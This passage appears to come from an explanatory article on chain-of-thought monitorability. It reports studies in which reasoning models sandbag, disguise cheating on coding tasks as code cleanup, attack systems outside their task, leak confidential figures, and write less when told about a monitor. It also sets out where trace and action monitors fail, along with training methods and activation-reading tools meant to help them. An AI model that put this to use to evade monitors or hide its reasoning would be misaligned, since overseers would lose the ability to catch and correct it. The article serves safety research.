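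With so few runs, a hint can also seem to work by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* how this misled OpenAI. During one training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Monitors then seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging because there was little sandbagging left to detect. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether a hint had an effect and the other 12 to score the monitor.

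In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Monitors did very poorly, however, on a test of whether a model was changing its answers to agree with the user.

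Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint or done anything "sketchy", helped monitors, especially after short traces. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more informative to a monitor than its reply alone. Psychologists would normally distrust an answer given after the event, but here the model could still see its original trace, and the monitor could also read a second trace.

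### GPT-6 Astra under ordinary conditions

Those results came from models released in 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability, even in tests where nobody gave the model a reason to hide anything. A monitor that read only traces did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the drop came from Astra's tendency to write less, and sometimes nothing. The gap was smaller when OpenAI compared longer traces.

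Shorter traces don't explain the whole difference. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its traces, even the long ones, gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Developers can't assume that a trace will always reveal more than the answer.

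On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, Astra often described its cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but it illustrates how a trace can mention an action and still mislead a monitor about it.

A monitor that saw only actions generally did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, as in the health questions, but some was not. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully.

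OpenAI says it released Astra partly because the model misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. But the monitor relied on the models' traces, so Astra's less informative traces could also have lowered its count. Tests that checked actions directly are more convincing. When the models could attack a system outside their assigned task, Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

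### Astra when researchers tell it to hide

The system card reports the adversarial tests separately. Researchers told the models in these tests to misbehave and sometimes to conceal it, so the results show what the models can do rather than what they usually do.

In one test, Astra and Sol each deliberately lowered their accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their traces still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

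Another test showed that Astra sometimes hides its reasoning without being told to. Researchers told it to attack a decoy system without mentioning monitoring, and the monitor reading its traces caught every successful attack. When they told Astra about the monitor, it wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Telling Astra about monitoring made little difference in the sandbagging test, so the effect depends on the task.

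Astra had more trouble hiding long reasoning. OpenAI had it secretly solve difficult mathematics problems during a coding task, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions always caught it, which agrees with the findings of METR and of Emmons and colleagues. However, the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which is conspicuous in a coding task. A model planning a theft might need to write mostly about file names and access rights, which would also come up in honest work.

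The British AI Security Institute also examined Astra and found that it reasons in a more compressed style than Sol, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The Institute could still generally follow the reasoning, but it often received no summary of it. In some long tests, as many as 80% of the summaries were missing. An outside monitor that depends on summaries can't catch problems in reasoning when the summary is missing.

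### When training rewards the wording of a trace

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model penalised during training for evidence of misconduct in its traces could learn to leave out the incriminating reasoning and continue the misconduct. The monitor would then flag less misconduct because the traces had become less informative.

Ericsson and Simon gave a similar warning when they separated thinking aloud from Level 3 instructions, which require people to explain or select their thoughts. A person who has to explain every move can later go back to working in silence, but training changes the model itself and so affects every later trace. Readers also can't tell from the prompt that anyone asked for a particular kind of wording. Unlike psychologists, developers can keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare it with the trained model.

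Dhoot and colleagues made such a comparison with four versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model often reached the right answer, then wrote that the hint disagreed but that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. It then followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the planted answer as if it had reached that answer itself. After the final stage, reinforcement learning, it still didn't admit to following hints as openly as it had at first. The study covered only one family of models and 100 questions, but it suggests that training can make a model better behaved and its remaining faults harder to see.

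Training may also affect how well a model can control its trace when someone asks it to. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them about a monitor made them only slightly more compliant. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance, which fell more than tenfold during the training of one small open model.

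But six months later, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, although the March study had led people to expect the opposite. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the wording of the traces, and is still looking for the cause. Its November study of earlier training stages may explain part of the change.

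### Rewarding traces for being informative

If training can make traces less informative, it might also be able to do the reverse. Bakker and Anwar reward a model when its trace makes its own output easier to predict. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. The program then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the traces. In simplified form, the reward for a trace is

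log(probability of the output after its own trace / average probability of that output after all the traces)

Suppose a model writes four traces, and the first leads to the answer "refuse". The probability of "refuse" is 0.8 after the first trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, so the average is 0.3. The reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "refuse" were equally likely after all four traces, reading the first trace would not help predict the answer, and the reward would be zero.

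This training uses no monitor, so the model can't learn a particular monitor's weaknesses. A model could still invent a private code in which, say, "carefully" meant that it was about to cheat. To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar add a penalty when the same trace starts to produce different outputs.

They tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide it from a monitor. It passed the tests it could see but failed others that the researchers had held back. For comparison, they also rewarded some copies of the model simply for writing more:

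| Model | Cheated | Solved the problem | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for informative traces | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Rewarded for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating, though it still missed more than 60% of it. The longer traces don't explain the improvement. Most of the benefit came from the model more often writing traces that led to correct code. Bakker and Anwar call this change in behaviour replacement, and distinguish it from revelation, where a model behaves as before but its trace shows what it is doing.

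A second model had learned to deny defects in a product when customers asked about them. After the training, it denied them in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

A model could earn the reward by stating its answer early in the trace. Bakker and Anwar checked for this by deleting such statements, and the monitors did almost as well without them. After the training, cutting the trace short also changed the outcome more than before in both the coding and the customer-service tests. This is some evidence that the traces had become more faithful as well as more predictive. On three sets of safety questions, however, the monitors improved although the traces had no more influence on the answers than before.

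Other researchers have tried more direct rewards. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) presents three ways to train models to be easier to monitor, one of which rewards a model according to how well a monitor does. Monitorability generally rose, though by different amounts for different models and monitors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) deals with training that accidentally rewards the wrong thing. It searches for a description of what the reward really favours, picking the one that most increases the model's reward when added to the prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know beforehand what is wrong. It then trains the model to state this aim in its trace.

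These methods place more demands on a trace than ordinary training does, so they are closer to Level 3 instructions than to thinking aloud. Unlike a psychologist, a developer may be happy to change how a model thinks if the result is safer and easier to read. But the developer then has to test the model again after training, and Bakker and Anwar don't yet know how well the gains hold up under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

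### Evidence besides the trace

The chess researchers discovered what players were still thinking about by recording their eye movements as well as their words. For a model, the most obvious second record is its actions. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's code during another task, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only traces, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor that could also see its actions. In the decoy test, such a monitor caught every successful attack, including some for which Astra had written no trace.

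Actions are less useful to a monitor when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. A wrong exam answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or pretended not to. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of Astra's or Sol's sandbagging on the questions about dangerous subjects, although it had access to everything except the instruction to sandbag. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

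A third source of evidence is the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns them into text. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

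A vague description wouldn't help the second copy much, just as "short brown hair" wouldn't help a witness facing a line-up of brown-haired men. But the training doesn't directly reward the first copy for being truthful or easy to understand, so a description could help with the reconstruction and still include invented details. The description is also another verbal report, so researchers have to check it against something else.

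Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. A monitor reading the trace would have missed these beliefs, which matter because a model may behave better in a test than elsewhere.

Anthropic now puts more emphasis on tools that inspect activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without words, and gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools.
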